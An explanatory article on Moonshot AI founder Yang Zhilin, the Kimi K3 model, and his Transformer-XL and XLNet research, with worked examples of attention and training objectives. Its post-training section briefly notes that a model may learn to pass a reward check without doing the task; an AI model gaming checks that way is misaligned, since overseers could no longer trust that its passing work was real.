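# Yang Zhilin and Moonshot AI: from doctoral research to the Kimi K3 model

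## Who Yang Zhilin is and what Moonshot AI makes

Yang Zhilin is a Chinese computer scientist who runs Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that makes the Kimi family of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers inside a model. In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government called it the world's largest open-source model by parameter count. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were still better overall, but reported that K3 generally beat the other models in its comparison.

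Those two American models run only where their owners allow it. Moonshot, which is based in China, promised to put K3's parameters online for anyone to download, even though US export rules cut the country off from many of the most advanced chips. Technology shares fell in Asia and the United States (Fortune, 2026), and attention turned to Yang, who had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Some Americans criticised him for not starting the company in the United States, and others blamed US immigration policy. *Moonshot AI's Zhilin Yang had job offer from Apple, former professor says* (Combs, 2026) quotes replies from his doctoral supervisor, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who remembered him as "quite determined to go back and build a start-up".

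Yang comes from Shantou, a coastal city in southern China's Guangdong province. He studied computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then at Carnegie Mellon, and interned at Google and Meta during his studies. Researchers know him best for two 2019 papers, Transformer-XL and XLNet, on how neural networks process language. Caixin Global, the English-language arm of a Chinese business news group, counts more than 52,000 citations to his work. Citing corporate filings, it also reports that he owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's main Chinese entity.

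Yang founded Moonshot in early 2023 with people he knew from Tsinghua. Its Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after his favourite Pink Floyd album, and Kimi is his English nickname. The company sells access to its models through a chatbot, a desktop program called Kimi Work for reports and spreadsheets, a programming tool called Kimi Code, and a paid connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the models. It has about 300 employees, according to NDTV's *Who Is Yang Zhilin?*, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies.

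| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1992 | Yang's birth in Shantou |
| 2011 | Yang enters Tsinghua University |
| 2015 | Yang begins his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon |
| 2019 | Yang completes his doctorate |
| Early 2023 | Founding of Moonshot AI |
| October 2023 | Launch of the Kimi chatbot |
| July 2025 | Release of Kimi K2 |
| 16 July 2026 | Release of Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Reported application for a Hong Kong stock market listing |
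| October 2026 | Release of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| December 2026 | Listing still pending |

Some newspapers date K3's release to Friday 17 July, a day later than the Beijing government does. Tech Buzz China (2026) dates Moonshot's founding to April 2023, while other accounts give March. The listing application is confidential, so there is no public document to check. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* traces the news to the Chinese outlet LatePost, and NDTV, relaying Reuters, reports a target listing date of early 2027.

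### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, that estimates what comes next in a text. Software picks one of the likely continuations, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Everything the model does, from answering a question to writing a program, comes from repeating this step.

The text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Companies usually bill by the token. At launch, Moonshot charged $3 per million tokens of new input to K3 and $15 per million tokens of output. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. K3's window is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

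The adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, start out more or less random and are set by training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting model can continue any kind of text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Further training, called post-training, gets it to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks.

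Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a check scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run the program against tests. The method is harder to apply when answers are hard to score, and a model may also learn to pass the check without doing the task.

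Models trained in this way can work as agents. Inside Privacy, summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026, defines agents as systems that "plan, reason, and use tools" to complete real tasks. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to a terminal, and ordinary software executes it. The output goes back into the context window, and the model writes the next command. A long job can take hundreds of these steps, and the record of them fills the window, which is one reason agent developers care so much about its size.

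What limits that size is mostly attention, the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Attention is the core of the transformer, the network design that has dominated language models since 2017. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token gets compared with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of an earlier token's value flows into the result. If Q, K and V stand for all the queries, keys and values, and d for the length of each query and key, then

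softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

is the whole operation. QKᵀ compares each query with each key by multiplying their entries pair by pair and adding up the products. Dividing by √d stops these scores from growing just because the lists are long. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V takes the weighted average of the values.

Suppose a model is processing the word "it" in "the cup fell because it", and consider only two earlier tokens, "cup" and "fell". Let d be 4, and let the numbers be as follows:

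- the query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 1)
- the key for "cup" is (1, 0, 1, 1), and its value is (10, 0)
- the key for "fell" is (0, 3, 1, 1), and its value is (0, 10)

Comparing "it" with "cup" gives 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 4. The same calculation for "fell" gives 2. Dividing both by √4 gives 2 and 1. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each of these powers, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 10.11. So "cup" gets a weight of 0.73 and "fell" a weight of 0.27, and the output is 0.73×(10, 0) + 0.27×(0, 10) = (7.3, 2.7). The model's internal representation of "it" now contains mostly information from "cup". Without the division by √d, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. In a real model, where the lists are much longer, skipping the division would tend to put nearly all the weight on a single token, which makes training difficult.

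These numbers come from the model's parameters and are not chosen by hand. A large model performs the operation many times in each of its many layers. This takes a lot of computation because the operation compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work, and a text of one million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons each time the operation runs. The model also has to keep the earlier keys and values in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache, or compute them again for each new token. Yang's doctoral research and the design of K3 both include ways of handling long text with less computation or memory.

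A larger model also requires more computation, because in a conventional network every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts avoids this by dividing much of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and using a small component called a router to select a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, fewer than 2%. The parameters used for a token are called activated parameters. Their share of the total is larger than the share of experts, because attention and some other parts run for every token. Using only a few experts reduces computation, but the others must stay in memory because the router may select them for the next token.

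A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters for download, so that other people can run the model on their own machines and train it further. Moonshot set itself a deadline of 27 July for releasing K3's weights, and The Decoder reported their publication. Few individuals can do much with them directly, because Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. Newspapers tend to call such models open-source, but open weights need not come with the training data or the code that produced them, and the licence may restrict their use.

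Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to give similar answers, which can cost far less than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the practice becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. O'Brien (2026) reports in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own DeepSeek moment* that in February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and that Beijing calls such accusations groundless.

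### The sources on Yang's life, and his age

Moonshot has published a lot about its models, but Yang has said little about himself. The company's technical papers and posts are the best evidence of how the models work, since the people who did the work wrote them, and outsiders can check the main features of the design once the weights are public. The posts are weaker evidence of how Kimi compares with its rivals, because K3's launch results mix public tests with Moonshot's own, and the models did not all run inside the same supporting software.

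Most of the biographical detail comes from press profiles. Caixin covers Yang's childhood and student years most fully, but its English page is an AI-generated summary marked "for reference only", so small details in it deserve some caution. The Financial Times profile, which Acento published in Spanish as *Yang Zhilin, aficionado del rock que fundó la empresa china Moonshot AI*, covers the company's bad years better, and takes some of its financial figures from an unnamed investor. According to NDTV, The Wall Street Journal quoted both of Yang's doctoral advisers and a fellow student.

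These profiles repeat the same attractive stories about the rock band at Tsinghua, the novel that turned Yang towards programming, and the Pink Floyd album. The Financial Times, quoted in MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin*, observes that Yang has built a "mythology" that helped to set Moonshot apart from the rest of China's AI industry. The stories may well be true, but they are also good publicity, and one profile repeating another does not confirm them.

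Salakhutdinov's first-hand recollections are valuable evidence of why Yang left the United States. But he posted them in July 2026, about seven years after the events, to correct what he called "confusion and misinformation" about a former student who had just become famous. There are fewer documents from the time, but they are in some ways more useful. A profile that the chipmaker NVIDIA put online during Yang's third year as a doctoral student confirms his home town (under its older spelling, Swatow), his two advisers and his Tsinghua degree. It also lists 11 papers in two years, nine with Yang as first author.

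Yang rarely gives interviews and has no public social-media account, according to Caixin. However, Startmag mentions a 2024 interview and a keynote speech at NVIDIA's developer conference in March 2026. Later that month, Yang talked to China Daily at a technology forum in Beijing, and BCCCI reprinted the interview as *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. Still, published explanations of Yang's decisions often come from other people.

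Reports differ on Yang's age. Caixin puts his birth in November 1992, which would make him 33 when K3 came out, four months before his birthday. The National (2026) gave his age as 34 the week of the release, and so did the Financial Times and Colliander (2026), in *Genikodaren bakom Kinas AI-chock*, a few weeks later. Perhaps they knew only his birth year and subtracted it from 2026. NDTV still gave his age as 33 after the listing application in September, which fits a birthday late in the year.

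## Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and the approach from Apple

Yang learned to program at Jinshan Middle School in Shantou, where he joined a training class for the informatics olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils. He had no background in programming, according to 中国新闻网's *让马斯克拿不准，让黄仁勋和美国政府唱反调，月之暗面的杨植麟到底是谁？* (2026), a profile by the state-run China News Service. NDTV says he was 17 when the intensive training began. He won a first prize in the Guangdong division, which entitled him to enter Tsinghua without sitting the national entrance examination. He also passed Tsinghua's own admissions test, then sat the national examination anyway and scored 667, the best science result in Shantou. A Ukrainian profile, InternetUA's *Китайський ШІ-тигр. Хто такий Ян Чжилінь* (2026), says he won a national first prize. The Guangdong account is more reliable, because China News Service names the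 region and connects the prize with his university place.

Yang entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermal engineering and moved to computer science in his second year. 财新's *月之暗面杨植麟* (2026), the Chinese article behind Caixin's English summary, confirms this and quotes an earlier interview with Tsinghua's computer science alumni association. In that interview, Yang described a Haruki Murakami novel with a brilliant programmer in it. He had forgotten the rest of the plot, but the character had made him long to write code late at night. As a boy he had wanted to be a rock star or a wandering poet, and he nearly chose the humanities. The novel cannot explain how Yang came to programming, since he won his olympiad prize before he got to Tsinghua and, according to Caixin, switched because computers still interested him more.

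### Tang Jie's laboratory

In the first term of his second year, Yang joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who later co-founded Zhipu, now one of Moonshot's main Chinese competitors. The best record of his work there comes from 2 November 2014, when he went before a panel as a candidate for Tsinghua's special scholarship, among the highest honours for its undergraduates. Tang spoke in his support. A photograph of the hearing spread online in July 2026, and the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported both men's remarks in *11年前清华一场答辩刷屏* (2026).

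Yang mainly studied how to stop rumours on social networks. The networks produced too much data to process quickly, so he devised an algorithm that split the work into parts a computer system could handle at the same time, and reported that it ran tens of times faster. Labelling examples by hand was expensive, so he used active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples most worth labelling. By his estimate, this cut the cost by 95%. Another algorithm processed posts as they arrived, allowing real-time monitoring. This work led to papers at three international conferences, KDD in 2013 and WSDM and CIKM in 2014. During a period at Stanford University, Yang worked under the computer scientist David Dill on predicting cancer from protein measurements and won an international competition called DREAM9, beating teams from Stanford and Columbia.

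He told the panel he ranked first in his year and had full marks in every programming course. When a panellist asked how he did it, he credited his classmates, who held six of the top ten places in the year. When someone else asked about an exciting moment in his research, Yang said he had spent a week failing to derive a formula for the CIKM paper, then suddenly saw how to do it while walking back to his dormitory with his headphones on.

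In recommending Yang for a prize, Tang called him the best and most gifted student he had met in recent years. Such praise is common in prize recommendations, and the report that companies such as Huawei and Tencent had adopted the parallel algorithm rests on what Tang and Yang told the panel. The papers and the competition result are easier to check and would be impressive for any undergraduate, but they are not closely related to Moonshot's current work. Yang became known for his work on language models at Carnegie Mellon.

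### Splay

The panel also asked Yang about his biggest setback. He replied that university had gone fairly smoothly and that his main regret was his band, which had entered a song contest and won only a prize for an original song.

The contest final had taken place the day before. Max (2026), in *那群在清华玩音乐的年轻人，后来成了中国AI的顶梁柱*, a feature about Tsinghua's student musicians, writes that Yang and two other computer science students, Zhou Ruofan and Zhou Xinyu, were at a restaurant outside the university's east gate when they decided to start a rock band. They formed it in June 2013 and named it Splay after the splay tree, a way of storing sorted data that moves each item a program looks up to the top, so that frequently used items stay quick to find. Their prize-winning song, "Bleeding", has English words by Yang and music by Zhou Xinyu, the lead guitarist, who later co-founded Moonshot with him.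 It is an angry song about obedience and illusion that echoes the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Yang also wrote the lyrics to "Daydream", in which a young man founds a company, takes it public, counts his banknotes and drives a Lamborghini. In a 2019 alumni interview, he said he understood why many young people around him were trying to climb the social ladder, but worried that he might become too mercenary himself. He meant the song partly as a reminder. Moonshot has since applied for a stock market listing.

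Newspapers disagree about what Yang did in the band. Caixin says he was the drummer. In July 2026, the Hong Kong newspaper Sing Tao described him as the lead singer and lyricist (星島日報, *月之暗面創辦人楊植麟背景曝光 清華學霸兼搖滾樂隊主音*, 2026). Six weeks later, it said he played drums (Harry, *AI新星楊植麟引領風潮 矽谷文化注入北京*, 2026).

Two sources much closer to the band also differ on Yang's role. At the 2014 hearing, Tang called him Splay's main drummer and main songwriter in Yang's presence. Splay's website, which Max found still online, lists him under the name Kimi as co-founder and singer, with the boast that he had the top grades and countless papers. Both descriptions are probably right. The other members Max names from the site are two guitarists and a bass player, none of them a drummer, and Max elsewhere describes Yang picking up drumsticks after a day in the laboratory.

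### Carnegie Mellon

Yang moved to Pittsburgh in 2015 and finished his doctorate in 2019. Carnegie Mellon confirmed to The National the completion date and his field, language and information technology. He took four years, while InternetUA gives six as the usual length. China News Service reports that Salakhutdinov congratulated Yang on his speed in a 2019 post and shared it again when K3 came out.

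His advisers were Salakhutdinov and William Cohen, a professor of machine learning. Cohen told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by NDTV, that Yang was "sort of like this hotshot from the top school in China". His professors recalled that he needed less guidance than other students and developed his ideas quickly. During his doctorate he interned at Google Brain, then Google's main deep-learning group, and at Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta. He interned at Google towards the end of his doctorate, around the time of Transformer-XL and XLNet.

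### What Apple asked

The story that Yang turned down Apple comes mainly from Salakhutdinov's July 2026 posts on X. InternetUA reports that Salakhutdinov ran AI research at Apple while he was supervising Yang. In its paraphrase of the posts, an Apple executive who reported directly to Tim Cook, then the chief executive, asked him whether Yang would agree to a proposal from the company, which was even prepared to let Yang work from its Beijing office. China News Service orders the events slightly differently, reporting that senior people at Apple approached Yang, he said he was going home, and Apple then suggested Beijing. Combs quotes Salakhutdinov directly on Yang's determination to start a company, but only paraphrases him as saying that Yang had several opportunities at American technology companies, including Apple.

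This is good evidence that someone near the top of Apple wanted to hire Yang, but weaker evidence of a job offer, which would normally come with a position and a salary. None of these articles cites a letter, a figure or a comment from Apple. A company can ask "Would he come?" before it has decided on any terms, and Salakhutdinov was recalling the question after about seven years.

The headline on Combs's article nevertheless refers to a "job offer from Apple" for Yang. By the end of July, InternetUA was describing a senior post under Tim Cook's inner circle, the kind of offer people do not refuse. In the next paragraph of the same article, however, the person who reports to Cook is the executive asking about Yang, so somebody retelling the story probably gave the executive's position to Yang.

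Whether or not Apple made a formal offer, the job would have been in Beijing, so Yang would not have needed an American visa. He could have gone home to a secure job at one of the world's richest companies, and he still said no. He refused because he wanted to run his own company, not because he wanted to live in China or had trouble with American immigration rules.

### Whether immigration rules drove him away

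Many Americans assumed in July 2026 that their country had pushed Yang out. According to InternetUA, the investor Vinod Khosla argued that immigration restrictions drive away highly skilled researchers. The general argument is hard to dismiss. Foreign graduates who want to work in the United States often need an H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that the government allocates by lottery because applicants outnumber places. Salakhutdinov conceded that the process can be "quite intimidating and uncertain", even for the best graduates. It may be worse for someone who wants to start a company, because a new founder lacks the lawyers that a large employer such as Apple has to handle the application.

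But Salakhutdinov denied that any of this explained Yang's departure, pointing out that many of his international doctoral students do stay. (InternetUA reports "most", a stronger claim than the "many" Combs quotes.) Other students' success in staying is weak evidence about why Yang left. Yang's own explanation at the time is better evidence. Salakhutdinov remembers him saying that if he did not at least try to start a company, "he would regret it for the rest of his life".

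Combs reports that some people blamed President Trump's increasingly strict immigration policies. Trump's policies since returning to office in 2025 may well be driving away the graduates of 2026, but they can't have influenced Yang, who finished his doctorate in 2019, during Trump's first term.

Salakhutdinov thought Yang was making a mistake by going back to China and advised against it. "That's not what I would have done in his shoes," he told The Wall Street Journal. Harry writes that Salakhutdinov tried hard to get Yang to stay. This is partly why his account of Yang's departure is credible, since a supervisor who wanted to keep his student in the country had good reason to notice a visa problem and try to help with it. Salakhutdinov instead remembers an ambitious student with a plan, and has since written that Yang was right.

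InternetUA dates Yang's first company, Recurrent AI, to 2016, when he was a year into his doctorate. If that is correct, he had already tried starting a company when he told his supervisor that he would regret never trying. He may have meant running one full-time, or Salakhutdinov may have combined several conversations. A 2016 founding would make it more likely that Yang was thinking about business well before he had to decide where to live.

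Yang's explanations are mostly available secondhand. Sing Tao prints the line about lifelong regret as if Yang had said it to its readers, and adds that only a founder could decide the direction of large models and the products made from them. China News Service adds that he saw great promise in the Chinese market. Both reasons are plausible, but neither outlet says when or on what occasion he gave them, and the mention of large models may partly reflect his later work.

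InternetUA explains Yang's return with a remark he made to Chinese media in March 2026, that China had spent decades building the world's best system for training talent. As quoted, Yang praises Chinese education but doesn't mention his own choice in 2019. The remark would work at least as well as an explanation of whom Moonshot hires.

According to NDTV, a fellow doctoral student told The Wall Street Journal that Yang was confident he could build models to compete with those of OpenAI and Google if somebody gave him enough money and computing power. This is probably the best account of what he wanted, although the former classmate was speaking in 2026, knowing how Yang's plans had turned out, and may have remembered the boldest things he said. It does not explain why he wanted to do this in Beijing, when money and computing power were easier to find in California. There is little evidence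 on that point, but Salakhutdinov remembers Yang's return to China and his start-up as a single plan.

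## Transformer-XL and XLNet, the doctoral research

When Yang left Pittsburgh in 2019, his reputation rested mainly on two papers written with Zihang Dai, another doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Transformer-XL, which they posted in January, gave language models a way to use text from outside their context window. XLNet introduced a new pre-training method in June, and for about a month it held the best published scores on many tests of language understanding. Both have since been superseded, and the largest model in either paper had 0.8 billion parameters, about 1/3,500 as many as K3.

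### Carrying memory across segments

Attention requires a lot of computation when text is long, so developers in 2018 usually cut their training text into segments of a few hundred characters or words and trained the model on each one separately. In *Transformer-XL*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a model trained this way could never learn a connection longer than a segment. They also noted that because the cuts ignored sentence boundaries, the model had to predict the first few words of each segment with almost no context.

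Their remedy was to keep the results of processing the previous segment. Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. Transformer-XL stores the hidden states of one segment and reuses them in the next. If *a* stands for the stored states from the layer below and *b* for the new segment's states from that layer, then each layer computes

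c = [SG(a) ∘ b]

queries = b·Wq, keys = c·Wk, values = c·Wv

The symbol ∘ means that the two segments are joined end to end, and Wq, Wk and Wv are tables of parameters. Only the new tokens have queries, but they can use keys and values from both segments.

SG stands for "stop gradient". Training normally works backwards from each prediction error, through all the calculations that led to it, to work out how to change the parameters. SG stops this process at the segment boundary and treats the stored states as fixed numbers. This saves a lot of memory because the computer can discard the intermediate steps for older segments. The drawback is that training can't use an error in the new segment to correct how the model computed the old states.

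Suppose a model has three layers and segments of four tokens. Token 13 is the first token of the fourth segment, so a conventional model would have no context for it at all. In Transformer-XL its context builds up layer by layer:

- Layer 1 combines token 13 with tokens 9 to 12.
- Layer 2 uses the layer 1 states of tokens 9 to 12, which already contain information from tokens 5 to 8.
- Layer 3 uses the layer 2 states of tokens 9 to 12, which contain information from as far back as tokens 1 to 4.

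Information can therefore travel 12 tokens, or three layers times four tokens. In general, the maximum reach is proportional to the number of layers times the segment length. Dai and colleagues' largest character-level model had 24 layers and an attention length of 784 characters in training, so its theoretical reach was nearly 19,000 characters. In practice, much of the information from that far back is lost because it has to pass through one layer after another.

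With segments of 512 tokens and a memory of the same length, a text of one million tokens needs about 770 million comparisons each time attention runs, instead of 500 billion. However, the model compares each token directly only with fairly recent ones, so information from older tokens reaches it only indirectly, through the more recent ones.

### Positions as distances

Reusing old states creates a problem with word order. Attention by itself does not account for order, so developers add numbers that encode each token's position, traditionally counted from the start of the segment. Yang and Quoc Le, a Google Brain researcher who co-wrote both papers, explained the problem in a post on Google's research blog, also titled *Transformer-XL* (Yang and Le, 2019). In their example, two segments of four tokens have the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, so the model cannot distinguish a token at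 position 2 in the old segment from one at position 2 in the new.

Transformer-XL uses the distance between two tokens instead. When it processes token *i*, the score for an earlier token *j* is

score(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + qᵢ·rᵢ₋ⱼ + u·kⱼ + v·rᵢ₋ⱼ

where q and k are the query and key, r is a list of numbers that depends only on the distance i − j, and u and v are learned lists that stay the same for every token. The term qᵢ·kⱼ is ordinary attention, a match between the contents of two tokens. With qᵢ·rᵢ₋ⱼ, the current token's content affects which distances count. The term u·kⱼ can make some words important wherever they occur, and v·rᵢ₋ⱼ can favour certain distances, such as short ones, whatever the words are. In the example above, token 12 is at distance 1 from token 13 and token 9 is at distance 4, and it doesn't matter that a segment boundary lies between them.

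Other researchers had already used relative positions in 2018 for translation and music, and Dai and colleagues credit them. Their version added the terms with u and v and calculated r from a fixed formula of sine waves, so that it also works at distances that did not occur in training. They trained one model on segments of 128 tokens and found that its predictions kept improving when it attended to 500 tokens at test time. With the older encodings, attending to more tokens did not improve predictions.

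### Transformer-XL's results

Researchers usually score word-level language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. They use bits per character for models that predict single characters. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Test | Measure | Best earlier result | Transformer-XL |
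|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Perplexity | 20.5 | 18.3 |
| One Billion Word (shuffled sentences) | Perplexity | 23.7 | 21.8 |
| Penn Treebank (a small corpus) | Perplexity | 55.3 | 54.5 |
| enwik8 (raw Wikipedia text) | Bits per character | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| text8 (simplified Wikipedia text) | Bits per character | 1.13 | 1.08 |

Model size does not explain most of these results. The WikiText-103 model had 257 million parameters, and the one it beat had 247 million. On enwik8, a 12-layer Transformer-XL with 41 million parameters matched an ordinary 64-layer transformer with 235 million. The Penn Treebank result is the least impressive, because the comparison leaves out models that had an extra round of tuning. One of those, from a 2017 paper by Yang, Dai, Salakhutdinov and Cohen, was very slightly better.

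Part of Transformer-XL's advantage came from recovering context lost when text is cut into segments, rather than from long memory. The sentences in One Billion Word are in random order, so remembering earlier ones should not help. But when Dai and colleagues removed the recurrence from a smaller model, its perplexity on the dataset rose from 25.2 to 27.1. They concluded that the stored states help at the start of a segment, where the cut has left a sentence without its beginning.

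To measure how much context the models used, Dai and colleagues gave them more text until adding more no longer improved predictions by a set margin. On the hardest tenth of predictions, Transformer-XL used about 900 words, 80% more than the 500 used by the best recurrent network, an older design that processes text one token at a time. A smaller Transformer-XL used 700 words, about 450% more than the 128 used by an ordinary transformer. The second comparison rather favors Transformer-XL, because the ordinary transformer scored exactly 128 on both easy and hard predictions and so was probably using all the text its window allowed.

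Dai and colleagues report that Transformer-XL ran up to 1,874 times faster than an ordinary Transformer in evaluation. The ordinary model moved its window along one character at a time and recomputed the whole window for each prediction, a procedure they call "extremely expensive". The speed-up was 363 times with a window of 800 characters and reached 1,874 only at 3,800. These figures show how much work the stored states save in evaluation, but they don't measure training speed.

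### XLNet and predicting words in any order

In early 2019, many researchers were more interested in BERT, which Google had introduced the previous autumn, than in language models that predict the next word. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai et al., 2019) mentions that some practitioners even questioned whether language modelling was worth pursuing if it did not improve results on other tasks. Yang and his colleagues developed XLNet to try to show that it could improve them.

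BERT learns by filling in blanks. Its training program hides about 15% of the tokens in a text, mostly behind a placeholder symbol, and the model has to restore them from the words on both sides. An ordinary language model uses only the words to the left. Using both sides helps with tasks such as classifying a review or finding the answer to a question in a passage. Developers prepare the model for these tasks with some further training, called fine-tuning.

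Yang and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this. The placeholder never appears in real text, so the model trains on something different from what it will later process. BERT also fills each blank independently of the others. Suppose "New York" and "Hong Kong" come before "is crowded" equally often in the training text, and both words of the name are hidden. BERT can at best give "New" and "Hong" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Kong" 50% each for the second. "Hong Kong" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and so does "Hong York". A model that fills the blanks one after the other can give "Hong" 50% and then "Kong" nearly 100%, so "Hong Kong" gets about 50%, in line with the training text.

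XLNet predicts tokens one after the other, but in a random order. If z is an ordering of the positions in a text, the training objective is to maximise

E[ Σₜ log p(x(zₜ) | x(z₁), …, x(zₜ₋₁)) ]

Here x(zₜ) is the token at the position that comes t-th in the ordering, p is the probability the model gives it when the earlier tokens in that ordering are known, and E is the average over all possible orderings. A four-token text has 24 of them. For "Hong Kong is crowded" and the ordering 3, 2, 4, 1, the sum is

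log p(is) + log p(Kong | is) + log p(crowded | is, Kong) + log p(Hong | is, Kong, crowded)

In this ordering, the model predicts "Hong" using only words to its right and "crowded" using only words to its left. Over many orderings, it learns to use context from both sides without any placeholder. The tokens keep their normal positions in the text, and the ordering changes only which of them the model can attend to.

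A model learns very little from predicting a word like "is" without any context, and models in early experiments learned slowly. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the large model to predict only about the last sixth of each ordering, where most of the context is available.

Random order also causes a difficulty that left-to-right models don't have. After "is", the next token to predict might be at position 2 or position 4, and an ordinary transformer would compute the same probabilities for both, so the model needs the target position as an input. But the representation of position 2 must leave out "Kong" while that word is being predicted, or the model could copy the answer, and it must include "Kong" when the model goes on to predict "crowded".

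Yang and colleagues solved this with two-stream attention, which keeps two representations of every position. The content stream, h, includes the token, as in an ordinary transformer. The query stream, g, includes the position but not the token. Each layer updates them as follows:

g(zₜ) ← attention with the query from g(zₜ), and keys and values from h(z₁) to h(zₜ₋₁)

h(zₜ) ← attention with the query from h(zₜ), and keys and values from h(z₁) to h(zₜ)

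The model makes its predictions from the query stream, g, and uses the content stream, h, as context for later predictions. After pre-training, developers can drop the query stream and use the content stream as an ordinary transformer. XLNet also uses Transformer-XL's stored segments and relative positions, and is named after it.

### How much the method contributed

Yang and his colleagues reported that XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks and, according to Packt Hub's *Google researchers present XLNet*, claimed the best published results on 18. Most of those results came from a model trained on far more text than BERT. According to KDnuggets' *XLNet Outperforms BERT on Several NLP Tasks* (2019), the original like-for-like comparison used only a smaller version of XLNet. Yang and his colleagues later added one for the large version, in which XLNet outperformed the best of three BERT variants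 on all 11 datasets.

The main reply came in July 2019 from researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's architecture and fill-in-the-blank objective, but trained the model for longer, on more text and in larger batches. They also dropped a secondary objective, judging whether two passages belonged together. They found that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". Their model scored 88.5 on the public leaderboard of GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, compared with 88.4 for XLNet.

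The table compares the large models on SQuAD 2.0 and MNLI. In SQuAD 2.0, a model must find the answer to a question in a passage or indicate that there is none. In MNLI, it must determine whether one sentence follows from another. The number of training sequences is the batch size multiplied by the number of training steps.

| Model | Training text | Training sequences | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
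| BERT, best of three variants | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 85.5 | 87.3 |
| XLNet, BERT's data | 13 GB | 0.26 billion | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa, BERT's data | 16 GB | 0.8 billion | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| XLNet, first full version | 126 GB | 1 billion | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa, full version | 160 GB | 4 billion | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| XLNet, final version | 158 GB | 4 billion | 90.6 | 90.8 |

The method that made XLNet famous accounts for less than half of the final model's improvement over BERT: 2.3 of 5.1 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.1 of 3.5 on MNLI. The rest came with about 12 times as much text, 16 times as many training sequences and settings borrowed from RoBERTa.

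RoBERTa's results don't prove that the idea was worthless, though, because RoBERTa trained for longer. Even on BERT's data, it trained on about three times as many sequences as XLNet, and the full RoBERTa trained on four times as many as the first full XLNet. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that other methods might also improve with more tuning. When Yang and colleagues repeated their training at RoBERTa's scale, XLNet scored higher than RoBERTa on most tests. On RACE, a collection of English exam questions for Chinese school pupils, it scored 85.4% to RoBERTa's 83.2%, but it remained slightly behind on two of the smaller GLUE tasks. This comparison still isn't quite equal, because XLNet's query stream requires extra computation for each sequence.

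The fairest test compares smaller models trained with the same data, batch size and number of steps. On SQuAD 2.0, the original BERT scored 76.3, Liu and colleagues' best retrained BERT scored 79.7, and XLNet scored 81.3. Better training therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between BERT and XLNet, leaving XLNet with a small lead of 1.6 points.

Some of that lead came from Transformer-XL. When Yang and colleagues trained it with BERT's objective, it scored 79.6 on the same test, so the permutation objective accounts for less than two of XLNet's five extra points. On RACE, the permutation objective contributed more than Transformer-XL did, but the total gain was only about two points.

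### What lasted

Today's large language models, Kimi included, predict text from left to right, as OpenAI's early GPT models did, instead of using the permutation objective. Yang and his colleagues had argued that left-to-right prediction was a serious limitation. In their example, a model processes the sentence "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" and must then pick out the name of Radiohead's singer. A left-to-right model represents "Thom Yorke" before it processes "Radiohead", so that representation does not connect the two.

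The argument was sound for models that answer by marking words in a passage. A chatbot writes its answer after processing both the passage and the question, so it can use all of the text anyway. Left-to-right training also needs no second stream, and it prepares a model to write text, which BERT and XLNet were not designed to do. XLNet solved its problem well, but the problem mattered much less once models began writing their answers.

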